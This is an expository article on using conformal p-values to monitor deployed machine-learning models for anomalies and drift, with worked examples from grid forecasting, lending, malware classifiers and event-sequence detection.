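# Conformal prediction for anomaly detection in deployed machine-learning systems, and its limits under drift

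## What a monitor of a deployed model has to decide

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches an error guarantee to a predictive model's output. It treats the model as a black box and assumes very little about the data, but it needs a set of trusted past observations. It scores how badly each of these observations fits the model, scores a new observation the same way, and bases its result only on where the new score ranks among the old ones. The technique was invented to measure confidence in each prediction, but the same ranking can also be used for anomaly detection, the search for observations that do not belong with the rest. It can therefore help people monitor machine-learning models after deployment, when the models run on live data and nobody checks every answer.

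Suppose a grid operator uses a model to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather forecast and the calendar. The model did well on last year's data, and the operator wants to know whether it still does. The true demand, which machine-learning researchers call the label, arrives within a day, and the operator can compare it with the forecast to measure the model's error. A lender whose model predicts which loan applicants are likely to default has a harder time checking it, because a default may take two years to show and the lender never learns what a rejected applicant would have done.

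The lender's position is common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and deals mainly with generative AI. It lists missing labels among the barriers to checking that a deployed system still works, since labels often come late, cost a lot or never come. Workshop participants also asked how to set a performance baseline and wanted thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for a review. Even where people could supply the labels, relying on them may defeat the detector's purpose. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2012), which deals with ship-traffic surveillance, points out that a detector meant to spare human analysts work cannot depend on them to confirm each of its decisions.

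Without labels, the lender can still look at the inputs. Many anomaly detectors learn from normal data alone and then give every new input a nonconformity score, which is higher for stranger inputs. One popular detector, the isolation forest, scores a point by how few random cuts of the data it takes to separate it from the others. Another draws a boundary around the normal data and measures the distance to it. These scores rank inputs well but have no units, so if an applicant scores 0.71, the lender cannot tell whether one normal applicant in ten scores that high or one in ten thousand. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that these algorithms supply neither the distribution of scores for normal data nor a threshold that would limit false alarms. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe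 practitioners who pick the threshold by intuition or from a plot, and who find out how many false alarms it causes only once the system is running.

### Basic terms

The *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that a statistical test can reject. For a monitor, it is that the new observation comes from the same distribution as the trusted past ones. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the null hypothesis for a card payment is that it comes from the distribution of normal transactions. Rejecting it does not establish fraud, since an honest customer who buys a grand piano may also make a payment unlike the others.

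A *p-value* measures the evidence against a null hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t for every t, so small values are rare. For example, if a coin lands heads 9 times in 10 tosses, the p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, against a bias towards heads, is the probability that a fair coin gives at least 9 heads, which is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. A conformal p-value measures the same kind of evidence by ranking a new observation's score among the scores of a *calibration set*, which consists of trusted past observations that were not used to train the model. It is the share of all these scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one.

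The *false alarm rate* is the probability that the monitor flags a normal observation. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less, the definition of a p-value caps that probability at 1 percent. The *power* is the probability that the monitor flags a real anomaly. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 payments in a day at this threshold and catches 15 of the 20 fraudulent ones. Its power that day is 75 percent. It should also expect up to about 100 false alarms among the 9,980 normal payments, so perhaps 100 of its 115 alarms are false, even though the false alarm rate is 1 percent. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the payment has a 1 percent chance of being normal. The expected share of false alarms among all alarms is the *false discovery rate*, which depends on how common fraud is.

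A higher threshold catches more anomalies but also disturbs more honest customers, and only a better score improves this trade-off. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches fraud. A detector that assigned scores at random would have valid p-values and keep its false alarm rate under the cap, but it would flag frauds no more often than normal payments.

In prediction, *coverage* is the probability that an interval contains the true value. The grid operator may want an interval for demand, say 4,200 megawatts plus or minus 300, instead of a single number. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, take as the usual goal a coverage of at least 1 − α, where the user picks the tolerated error α; α = 0.1 gives 90 percent. An operator who raises an alarm whenever demand falls outside a 90 percent interval will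 have a false alarm rate of at most 10 percent. Statisticians call the coverage guarantee *marginal* because the probability is an average over everything that can vary. For example, intervals that contain the true demand on 98 percent of weekdays and 70 percent of weekend days still have 90 percent coverage overall.

### Exchangeability

All these guarantees require some assumption about how the new observation relates to the old ones. Statistics courses usually assume independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods need only the weaker assumption that the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite collection, such as cards from a shuffled deck.

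If 100 scores are exchangeable and no two tie, the newest is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how poor the model is.

Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables, each 0 or 1, where the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each and the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Each variable equals 1 half the time, but only a quarter of the time when the other is 1, so the two are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because swapping them changes none of the four probabilities. A fair coin toss can generate such a pair. If it lands heads, the values are 0 and 1 in random order, and if it lands tails, two more fair coin tosses determine the values.

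Time series tend not to be exchangeable, and this can be true even when the underlying process isn't changing. Suppose each hour's temperature, as a deviation from the seasonal norm, equals 0.9 times the previous hour's deviation plus fresh random noise, and the process has run long enough to settle down. Every hour then has the same distribution. But neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, while hours two apart have a correlation of 0.81, so swapping the second and third hours changes the joint distribution. If a forecaster's errors behave like this, large errors come in clusters, and a false alarm at noon makes another at one o'clock more likely.

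Hennhöfer and colleagues treat the exchangeability assumption as a limitation of the classical formulation, not of conformal methods in general, since newer variants relax it. That is fair, but a deployed model nearly always receives its data in time order, so operators usually face the case that the classical theory handles poorly.

### An odd observation or a changed process

An operator may want to know whether a particular observation is odd, or whether the process generating the observations has changed. These two problems require different statistics, and a monitor built for one can do badly at the other.

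In the grid example, a faulty meter might report zero demand for an hour, causing an enormous forecast error before everything returns to normal. One tiny p-value captures the whole event. If a large factory opens at the edge of the city instead, every forecast comes out slightly too low. The p-values might hover between 0.1 and 0.3, and a monitor that compares each of them with 0.05 would never raise an alarm. Together, however, they are strong evidence of a change. If p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as they ideally are while nothing has changed, the probability of ten in a row below 0.3 is about 6 in a million.

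The opposite mistake is to read each odd observation as a sign of change. An hourly test at a threshold of 0.01 can raise about 88 false alarms a year on a process that has not changed. An operator who retrained the model at every alarm would retrain it needlessly about every four days. Sequential tests, which accumulate evidence along the stream, avoid this by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but they take longer to detect a real change. When a change is lasting, the operator cares less about whether an alarm comes than about the *detection delay*, the number of observations between the change and the alarm.

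The boundary between the two problems is partly a matter of degree. Hennhöfer and colleagues illustrate change detection with a stream of 2,000 observations in which the share of anomalies is zero for the first thousand and then rises steadily to 100 percent. Shortly after the midpoint, anomalies are still exceptions. By the end, every observation is anomalous, and it makes more sense to say that the process has changed.

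A suspicious payment and a changed process also call for different responses. The payment goes to a reviewer, who may ring the customer. The changed process may need a new calibration set or a new model, and stopping one payment does not fix it. Organisations do not always have either response ready. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

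### Kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time in the distribution of the data. It can be abrupt, as when the factory opened overnight, or gradual, as when households replace gas boilers with heat pumps over ten years. A predictive model works with pairs of inputs and outcomes, so one can classify drift by which part of the relation between them changes.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs (covariates) changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, the lender starts advertising at universities and gets many young applicants with short credit histories. An applicant with a given file is as likely to repay as before, but the mix of files has changed. Ordinary students will look anomalous compared with a calibration set of middle-aged applicants.

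In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the outcomes change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses a model to recognise influenza from symptoms. During an epidemic, the clinic sees five times as many influenza patients as it did last month, but the symptoms of influenza patients and of patients with other illnesses are the same as before.

In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, after interest rates rise sharply, applicants whose files would have predicted safe repayment two years ago default more often.

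These types are idealised, and real drift mixes them. Their definitions also overlap. A label shift changes the relation between input and outcome too, since a given cough is more likely to mean influenza during the epidemic than before it. That change, however, follows entirely from the new label frequencies.

How soon a monitor can detect a shift depends on whether it has to wait for labels. The students appear in the lender's inputs on the first day. An epidemic usually changes the inputs too, because influenza patients differ from other patients. But a concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, and then no detector that uses only inputs can find it, however good its scores are. The lender would learn of it from the defaults, two years later.

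### A short history

Conformal prediction grew out of work on the support vector machine, a classification method that Vladimir Vapnik had helped to develop. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vapnik observed that the method made good predictions but gave no usable estimate of how far to trust any one of them. To get one, they tried both possible labels for the new example and measured how strange each made the data look. They explained the resulting number with a lottery. If it is 0.05, a wrong prediction is as likely as winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair draw. In a trial with handwritten 2s and 7s from the US mail, their own classifier made 5 errors in 100 and the standard support vector machine made 1, so they kept the standard machine's predictions and attached their measure of confidence to them. Conformal methods still typically separate the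 guarantee from the model in this way. According to the historical notes of Angelopoulos and colleagues, Papadopoulos and co-workers introduced the version with a separate calibration set in 2002, and the first book on the subject followed in 2005.

A few years later, Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) applied the idea to anomaly detection in ship traffic, in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. Their 2012 paper extended it to ships that behave strangely on only part of their route. Bates and colleagues then studied what happens when many new observations share one calibration set, which earlier work on conformal outlier detection had not addressed. Software has lagged behind the theory. A paper by Hennhöfer and colleagues, published in September 2026 by the annual symposium on conformal prediction, presents nonconform, a Python package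 that turns the scores of existing detectors into conformal p-values and includes tools for covariate shift and change detection. To their knowledge, it is the only Python package built around conformal anomaly detection; the established conformal libraries mostly serve regression and classification.

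## Turning a prediction error into a p-value

The simplest way to compute a conformal p-value is *split conformal calibration*, which uses some of the trusted past data to train the model and the rest to calibrate it. For the grid operator, who has a record of past forecasts and true demand, it takes four steps:

1. Train the forecasting model on some of the past days.
2. Let the model forecast the other n days, which form the calibration set, and record a nonconformity score for each. Here the score is the absolute difference between forecast and true demand.
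3. When the demand for a new day arrives, compute its score in the same way.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 99 days. The model forecasts 4,200 megawatts for the new day and demand turns out to be 4,650, an error of 450. If three of the 99 calibration errors are 450 megawatts or more, then p = (1 + 3) / 100 = 0.04. An operator would flag the day at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01. The lender, who has no labels yet, can use an anomaly detector's score in place of the prediction error in the same formula.

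The calibration days must be new to the model, because models fit their training data better than new data. If a model memorised its training days, its error on each would be zero, and calibrating with those errors would make almost every new day look extreme. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values*, warn of the same mistake with anomaly detectors, whose scores on training data tend to understate how unusual new normal data will look.

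Calibration data can also leak into the model in less obvious ways. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone trains two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. This voids the guarantee because the calibration errors helped to pick the model and the new error did not. Some anomaly detectors recompute their scores for each batch of data, so they have no fixed scoring rule to calibrate. The nonconform package blocks several detectors for this reason, according to its documentation page *Understanding Conformal Inference*.

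The training data, however, can come from almost any source. The operator can keep a model that a vendor trained years ago on another region's demand and calibrate it on last winter's days. Its forecasts may be poor, but the p-values are valid as long as the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable.

### Why small p-values are rare

For a normal observation and any threshold t, the probability that the p-value is at most t is no greater than t. The proof uses only the fact that exchangeable scores are equally likely to appear in any order.

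The n calibration scores and the new score form a pool of n + 1 scores. The p-value is the share of the pool that is at least as large as the new score, including the new score itself. It is at most t exactly when no more than t(n + 1) scores in the pool are at least that large.

We can sort the pool from largest to smallest, breaking ties at random. At least r scores are as large as the one in place r, namely that score and the r − 1 ahead of it, so only scores in the first m places can have a p-value of t or less. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, so it is in the first m with probability m/(n + 1), which is at most t. The probability that its p-value is t or less is therefore also at most t. With 99 calibration errors and a threshold of 0.05, m is 5 and the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5/100.

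The result holds even when n is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive it from the *permutation test*, which compares a statistic of the data in their actual order with its value in every other order. A hundred scores have 100! possible orders, but only which score comes last matters here, so the orders fall into 100 groups of equal size, one for each score that could come last.

Rounding makes the test slightly conservative. With 50 calibration points and a threshold of 0.05, t(n + 1) is 2.55, which rounds down to m = 2, so the false alarm rate is at most 2/51, or 3.9 percent. If no scores tie, the false alarm rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below the threshold.

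The guarantee is marginal, so an operator who happens to calibrate on 99 unusually calm days will get more false alarms than the threshold suggests. It also covers only one new day at a time. Bates and colleagues stress that p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, which matters when screening many observations together.

### The added one and tied scores

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score as a member of the pool, which can change decisions. In an example from nonconform, 5 of 100 calibration scores are higher than the new one. The plain share, 0.05, would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.05, but the correct p-value, 6/101 or about 0.059, would not. An operator who used the plain share would flag a normal observation whenever 5 or fewer calibration scores were at least as large, which happens 5.9 percent of the time.

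The error is worse at small thresholds. Without the correction, a new score above all 99 calibration scores would have a p-value of zero and would raise an alarm at any threshold. A normal day produces such a score 1 time in 100, so at a threshold of 0.001 the false alarm rate would be ten times too high. According to the historical notes of Angelopoulos and colleagues, statisticians made a similar mistake for decades. They commonly left out the added one when they ran permutation tests on a random sample of orderings, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 how badly this could inflate the error rate.

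Ties push in the other direction. Suppose the operator records errors to the nearest 100 megawatts, the new error is 400, three calibration errors are larger and ten are equal to it. The formula counts all thirteen and gives p = 0.14. This is valid but cautious, because a fair tie-break would put some of the ten equal errors below the new one. The randomised version draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

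p = (number of larger scores + U × (number of equal scores + 1)) / (n + 1).

In the example, p then lies between 0.03 and 0.14. For a normal observation the randomised p-value is exactly uniform, so the false alarm rate equals the threshold instead of staying below it. However, two runs on the same data can give different results, which is awkward if someone has to explain why a customer's payment was stopped.

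nonconform advises against randomising with small calibration sets, because the p-values may come out too small and work against control of the false discovery rate. That cannot be a flaw in the guarantee for a single observation, which holds on average at any calibration size. The warning makes more sense for someone who screens many observations with one small calibration set and has given up the safety margin of the cautious formula.

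### Prediction intervals and p-values

An operator can also use the 99 errors to build a prediction interval before the demand is known. For 90 percent coverage, the operator adds the 90th smallest error to the forecast and subtracts it from the forecast to get the interval's two ends. If that error is 300 megawatts, the interval runs from 3,900 to 4,500 megawatts. In general, for n calibration errors and coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

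Flagging a day when its demand falls outside this interval is the same as flagging it when p is at most α. With α = 0.1, a p-value of at most 0.1 means no more than 9 of the 99 calibration errors are at least as large as the new one. At least 90 are then smaller, so the new error exceeds the 90th smallest and the demand lies outside the interval. Each step also works in reverse. The demand of 4,650 megawatts, with p = 0.04, is outside the 90 and 96 percent intervals but inside the 97 percent interval.

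The equivalence holds for any score, not only the absolute error. The operator can try every possible outcome y, compute the p-value the day would have if y occurred, and keep the outcomes whose p-value is above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that these outcomes form exactly the conformal prediction set. Since the true outcome is outside the set exactly when its p-value is at most α, a coverage of at least 1 − α and a false alarm rate of at most α are the same guarantee.

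The operator can publish the interval the day before and use it to decide how much reserve capacity to hold. The operator can compute the p-value only once the true demand is known, but the p-value shows how extreme the error was, whereas the interval shows only whether demand fell inside it.

### How small a p-value can be

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new error is larger than every calibration error. With 99 calibration errors this minimum is 0.01, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.001 would never raise an alarm. That threshold requires at least 999 calibration errors. The corresponding prediction interval has the same limit. For 99.9 percent coverage, the operator would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the method returns an interval that contains every possible demand.

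The smallest p-value also does not show how large the error was. If the largest calibration error is 700 megawatts, errors of 701 and 7,000 megawatts both have p = 0.01. Randomising the p-value does not help much, because both errors would have the same 1 in 10 chance of a p-value of at most 0.001.

nonconform suggests a minimum of 50 to 100 calibration points, but 50 points cannot produce a p-value below 0.0196. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a common view that 1,000 suffice for most applications. An operator with hourly data collects 999 errors in six weeks. With daily data it takes 2.7 years, and by then the early errors may no longer represent the grid. At a threshold of 0.001, a calibration set of 999 also leaves no room for contamination. If one unnoticed meter fault is in it, with an error larger than any that follows, the smallest attainable p-value rises to 0.002 and the monitor falls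 silent.

One way around the limit is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and compute the p-value from its tail. The nonconform package offers this method, which can produce arbitrarily small p-values. But the curve is an extrapolation beyond the largest calibration score, and Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the method is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Using the same data for training and calibration

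Split calibration is wasteful when data are scarce, because the model cannot learn from the days set aside for calibration. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) also objects that the results depend on a random split, so dividing the same data differently can flag different observations. Several methods avoid the split, but they require more computation and usually have weaker validity guarantees.

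**Full conformal prediction** keeps the whole guarantee. It adds the new observation to the n old ones, trains the model on all n + 1 and uses that model to score each of them. Because the training data includes the new observation along with the others, the scores are exchangeable and the proof above applies. The training procedure must ignore the order of the data, which rules out a forecaster that gives recent observations more weight.

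To find a prediction interval with full conformal prediction, the operator would in principle have to retrain the model for every possible value of demand. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) cites this computational burden as a reason practitioners have avoided the method. Monitoring requires less computation, because once the true demand is known the operator needs to test only that value, which takes one retraining per day. That is feasible for a small regression model but not for one that takes a week to train. A flexible model may also fit the anomaly it has just been trained on, which shrinks the anomaly's score and reduces the test's power.

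**Cross-conformal prediction** needs only a few models. It divides the data into K folds and trains K models, each on all the data except one fold. Each model then scores the fold left out of its training and the new observation. The p-value has the usual form, but the new observation's score is compared with each old observation's score using the model that did not train on that old observation. Every old observation is used for both training and calibration.

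The proven bound on the false alarm rate is now roughly 2α instead of α. For 1,000 observations, ten folds and a threshold of 0.05, the bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues is 11.7 percent. They explain the doubling by treating each comparison between two observations as a game won by the one with the larger score. In split calibration each observation has a single score, so the results form a ranking, and only the top four of ten observations can win six or more games. When different models score different games, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A. With such cycles, seven of ten observations can each win six games. Up to about twice as many observations can therefore look extreme at once as in a ranking.

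**The jackknife** is an older method that trains n models, each with one observation left out, and uses each model's error on its left-out observation for calibration. For the new observation, it uses a model trained on all n. This small difference in training size can make the p-values invalid. Angelopoulos and colleagues imagine an algorithm that always predicts 0 after training on an even number of observations and always predicts 1 after training on an odd number. If every true value is 0 and n is odd, all the calibration errors are 0 but the error on every new observation is 1, so the monitor would give every normal observation the smallest possible p-value.

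The example shows that the jackknife relies on the model being stable when one observation is added, although no sensible forecaster behaves like the one described. The **jackknife+** avoids this reliance by comparing each old observation with the new one under the same model, as cross-conformal prediction does. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves that jackknife+ intervals have coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any data distribution, and gives examples showing that a better proof could not remove the factor of 2.

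In practice, the coverage of these methods tends to be close to 1 − α, so the factor of 2 matters mainly to those who need a proven limit. They can halve the threshold, but this reduces power. With very few observations, the available guarantees are also further apart. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) applies both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ to estimating, for example, what would have happened in a region without a new policy, by comparing it with other regions. By its formulas, with 20 regions in all, full conformal prediction can guarantee 95, 90 or 85 percent coverage, and the jackknife+ 95, 85 or 75 percent.

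The jackknife+ also gives weaker protection against an unlucky data set than split calibration does. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for some training algorithms, the intervals miss every future outcome for a fraction of data sets close to α. With split calibration and independent data, the coverage for a given calibration set approaches or exceeds the target as the set grows.

**Bootstrap variants** train many models on random resamples of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample misses some observations, and the models that did not see an observation provide its calibration score. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) introduced the approach for prediction. It suits people who already average many such models to improve their forecasts, because they train the models anyway. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the guarantees vary across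 all these resampling methods and do not match the exact guarantee of split calibration.

Hennhöfer and Preisach adapted these methods to anomaly detection and tested all but the bootstrap variant on ten benchmark data sets. They used an isolation forest as the detector and set a target false discovery rate of 20 percent. Every method kept the average false discovery rate below the target. The table shows the average power on seven of the data sets, with the smaller ones first. CV+ is the version of the jackknife+ that leaves out a whole fold at a time.

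| Data set | Split | CV+ | Jackknife+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC (breast cancer) | 31.5% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| Ionosphere | 4.6% | 7.4% | 15.0% |
| Breast | 78.7% | 86.6% | 88.1% |
| Cardio | 28.5% | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| Musk | 25.9% | 19.5% | too costly |
| Mammography | 15.0% | 11.1% | too costly |
| Fraud | 66.6% | 68.4% | too costly |

The gains from resampling are large on some of the small data sets but mostly disappear on the larger ones, where split calibration sometimes does better. Hennhöfer and Preisach acknowledge that the resampling methods had more calibration scores and could therefore reach smaller p-values. Part of the gain probably comes from this rather than from better detectors.

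Their p-values also differ from the original jackknife+, which compares scores under one model at a time. Each p-value is instead based on comparing the median of the new observation's scores under all the models with every calibration score. The proof of the 2α limit relies on comparing under one model at a time, so it does not carry over directly, and the evidence that these p-values are valid is mainly experimental. For someone with thousands of trusted observations, split calibration is still easier to defend.

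### What the p-value does not mean

The chance that a day with a p-value of 0.04 is anomalous depends on how common anomalies are, as with the bank's payments. The calibration set holds only normal days, so it contains no information about how common anomalies are, and the p-value does not mean that the day has a 96 percent chance of being anomalous.

P-values can be valid even when the model is poor. If the operator replaced the forecaster with one that predicts 4,000 megawatts every day, the calibration errors would grow along with the errors on new days, and the false alarm rate would stay under its cap. But an error of 450 megawatts might now be smaller than 40 of the 99 calibration errors, giving a p-value of 0.41, and the monitor would miss an anomaly that it caught with the better model. A long run of unremarkable p-values suggests that the model's errors are about as large as they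 were during calibration, which is reassuring only if the calibration errors were small enough.

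## Choosing the score, and what each score misses

A conformal p-value is valid for any scoring rule that stays fixed from calibration to use, but its power to detect anomalies depends on how the score orders observations. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending Transcend* that a transformation that preserves this order leaves every p-value unchanged. The grid operator can therefore square the absolute errors without changing any alarms. Replacing the forecast error with a measure of how unusual the weather is would reorder the days and change which anomalies the monitor can catch.

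Choosing between scores by experiment is hard because examples of anomalies are scarce. In *The efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection*, Smith (2016) studied ship tracks and proposed two criteria, based on average p-values, that need no labelled anomalies. But any such criterion depends on an assumption about what anomalies will look like, so it helps to know in advance what each kind of score tends to miss.

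### Scores that need the outcome

Forecast error measures what the operator cares about, and it can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Conformal Anomaly Detection on Spatio-Temporal Observations with Missing Data* (2021) uses it for road traffic, where the score is the gap between the measured flow and the flow that several regression models jointly predict. Traffic data are not exchangeable, so the guarantee is only approximate.

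Even the absolute error can hide a harmful change. Suppose the operator's forecasts used to be too high as often as too low. After a factory opens, they are always too low, but by the same amounts as before. The absolute errors have the same distribution, so the p-values do too, although the grid now runs short every day. If the operator used the signed error, demand minus forecast, nearly all the p-values would be below about 0.5. Ten p-values in a row below 0.5 would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if nothing had changed and the days were independent.

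The larger problem is the wait for labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that several drift detectors for malware need accurate labels promptly, but that labels often arrive late. If the lender monitored prediction errors, today's alarms would be about loans made two years ago.

The labels that arrive may also be unrepresentative, like the lender's, which exclude rejected applicants. In malware detection, analysts often label the apps that the classifier was least sure about. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) warns that these labels give little evidence of how well the classifier handles the rest.

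A monitor may need labels both to calibrate and to score new observations. The calibration data can be labelled as normal after the outcomes are known, but labels for new observations are harder to get in time. The lender can therefore calibrate an input-based score on past applicants who repaid, apply it to today's applicants, and check the forecast errors once it knows who defaulted.

### Scores that need only the input

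**Reconstruction error** is the difference between an input and the version a model rebuilds after compressing that input into a few numbers. The model needs only normal inputs for training, but the score misses any anomaly that the model can rebuild. For example, if applicants' debts rise in proportion to their incomes, principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest such model, might describe both with a position along a line. An applicant with a hundred times the usual income and debt is still on that line, so the reconstruction error is almost zero.

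**Likelihood** comes from a model of how common each kind of input is, and rarer inputs get higher scores. Such a model is hard to learn when inputs have many variables, and the input with the highest likelihood may be one that never occurs. For example, if an input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal values, the likelihood is highest when all of them are zero, but the squares of the values in a real input nearly always add up to between 800 and 1,200. A broken sensor array that returned only zeros would therefore get the lowest possible anomaly score.

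**Distance** scores measure how far an input is from its nearest trusted neighbours or from the centre of its class. They usually compare *features*, the numbers that a neural network computes from the input, so they miss whatever the features leave out. If a network learned to recognise car models regardless of colour, the distances may not change even if every new car is green. A fraudulent payment that closely imitates a normal one also has a small distance.

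**Classifier confidence** is the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer. A related score, entropy, measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. Both are available as soon as the classifier runs, but they miss errors that it makes with high confidence.

A language model can also **state its confidence** in words, which lets an operator monitor a vendor's model without access to its internals. This score has the same weakness as the last, and another because the model states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose the model stated 95 percent confidence on 60 of 99 correct calibration answers and 90 percent on the other 39. A new answer at 90 percent has p = (1 + 39) / 100 = 0.40, so a drop from 95 to 90 percent on one answer could never raise an alarm at a useful threshold.

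*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several scores to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It turns each score into a conformal p-value using prompts that did not cause hallucinations, then combines the p-values with a procedure that allows for dependence between them. With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate stays below its target with high probability. Combining scores improves detection only if they miss different hallucinations.

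### Harmful changes that raise no alarm

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a classifier to separate plastic bottles from glass, with one minus the classifier's confidence as the score. A drinks company then redesigns its plastic bottles to look like glass. The classifier used to call them plastic with about 97 percent confidence, and now it calls them glass with about the same confidence. The distribution of scores has not changed, so the p-values look no more unusual than before and the false alarm rate is still correct, even though the plant is now sorting plastic into the glass.

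A distance score might catch the new bottles, because the images have changed. It could not catch a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the lender's after interest rates rise. Ngnie proves a related result in *CP-POL + PPI*. Without assumptions about the structure of the problem, no test that uses only the features can reliably recognise classes whose labels are missing from the training and calibration data.

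A monitor can also miss a fault that makes the scores unusually low. Suppose the operator's meter breaks and the data system replaces each missing reading with the forecast. The error is then zero, smaller than all 99 calibration errors, and the p-value is 1. The monitor would raise no alarm however long the fault lasted.

A *two-sided p-value* protects against this. The operator computes a second p-value from the share of scores at most as large as the new one, then doubles the smaller of the two p-values. In the example the second p-value is 1/100, so the two-sided p-value is 0.02. The doubling keeps the false alarm rate under its cap but makes large errors harder to detect. The p-value for the day with an error of 450 megawatts would rise from 0.04 to 0.08.

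### Event sequences

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, ran into unusually low scores in their own experiments. Their method, CADES, looks for anomalies in sequences of timed events, such as server logs and earthquake records. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network learns how often each type of event normally occurs, given the events so far.
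2. CADES uses these rates to stretch and compress time. If the sequence is normal and the network is accurate, events in the new time occur at random, at an average rate of one per unit.
3. Two scores measure departures from this pattern. One checks whether the event times are uniform over the whole period, and the other whether the gaps between events follow the exponential distribution that random events produce.

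If a server stops halfway through the period, all its events fall in the first half and the event-time score is high. If events occur at regular intervals, they cover the period more evenly than random events would, and the score is unusually low. In two such scenarios, a one-sided test with this score tended to give anomalous sequences larger p-values than normal ones.

An older statistic, the sum of the squared gaps divided by the length of the period, has a similar weakness. It is about 2 for a random sequence, but it is also 2 for a perfectly regular sequence with fifty gaps of exactly 2 in a period of 100.

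CADES computes a two-sided p-value for each score, takes the smaller and doubles it again to account for using two scores. With n calibration sequences, the smallest possible result is therefore 4/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.01 requires at least 399 sequences instead of the 99 needed for a single one-sided p-value.

On three sets of earthquake data, with a threshold of 0.05, CADES detected 95.5, 100 and 98.4 percent of the anomalous sequences. The better of two earlier methods detected 74.3, 100 and 69.2 percent. On server logs, the earlier methods had false alarm rates far above the target, probably because they calculated p-values from the same data used to train their models. The false alarm rate of CADES was below the target on average. Zhang and colleagues also prove a stronger, calibration-conditional guarantee, but their experiments rely on the marginal one because the stronger one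 would have made the test too cautious with so little data.

### Malware

Malware authors keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so malware classifiers get worse over time. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, used conformal p-values to decide which of a classifier's predictions to reject. It scored how badly an app fitted the class the classifier had chosen, then ranked that score among the scores of earlier apps in that class. Apps with low p-values went into quarantine for an analyst to examine.

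Barbero and colleagues found that the original test was too easy because it combined two data sets, which made the difference between training and test malware unnaturally large. They tested their successor method, Transcendent, on 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, using the first year for training and calibration. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that the classifier catches with the share of its malware verdicts that are correct; 1 is perfect. Without rejection, the average F1 over the next 48 months was between 0.44 and 0.48. On the predictions Transcendent kept, it was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the variant. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, and an average company's analysts could label an estimated 80 a day.

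When Barbero and colleagues rejected apps by the classifier's raw probabilities instead, the average F1 was only 0.39 to 0.53. They credit the p-values for the difference, but within a class, a p-value preserves the order of the scores, so a threshold on p-values corresponds to some threshold on the scores. The difference is therefore hard to explain by ranking alone, and the underlying scores or the tuning of the thresholds probably contributed. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise F1 while rejecting less than 15 percent of the calibration apps, so the thresholds don't guarantee anything about false alarms.

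Later researchers also used scores to choose which apps analysts should label for retraining, and Transcendent did less well at this. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) adapted Transcendent to this task and got better results with its own method. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that Transcendent had lower F1 scores and missed more malware than newer methods, particularly when analysts could label only a few apps.

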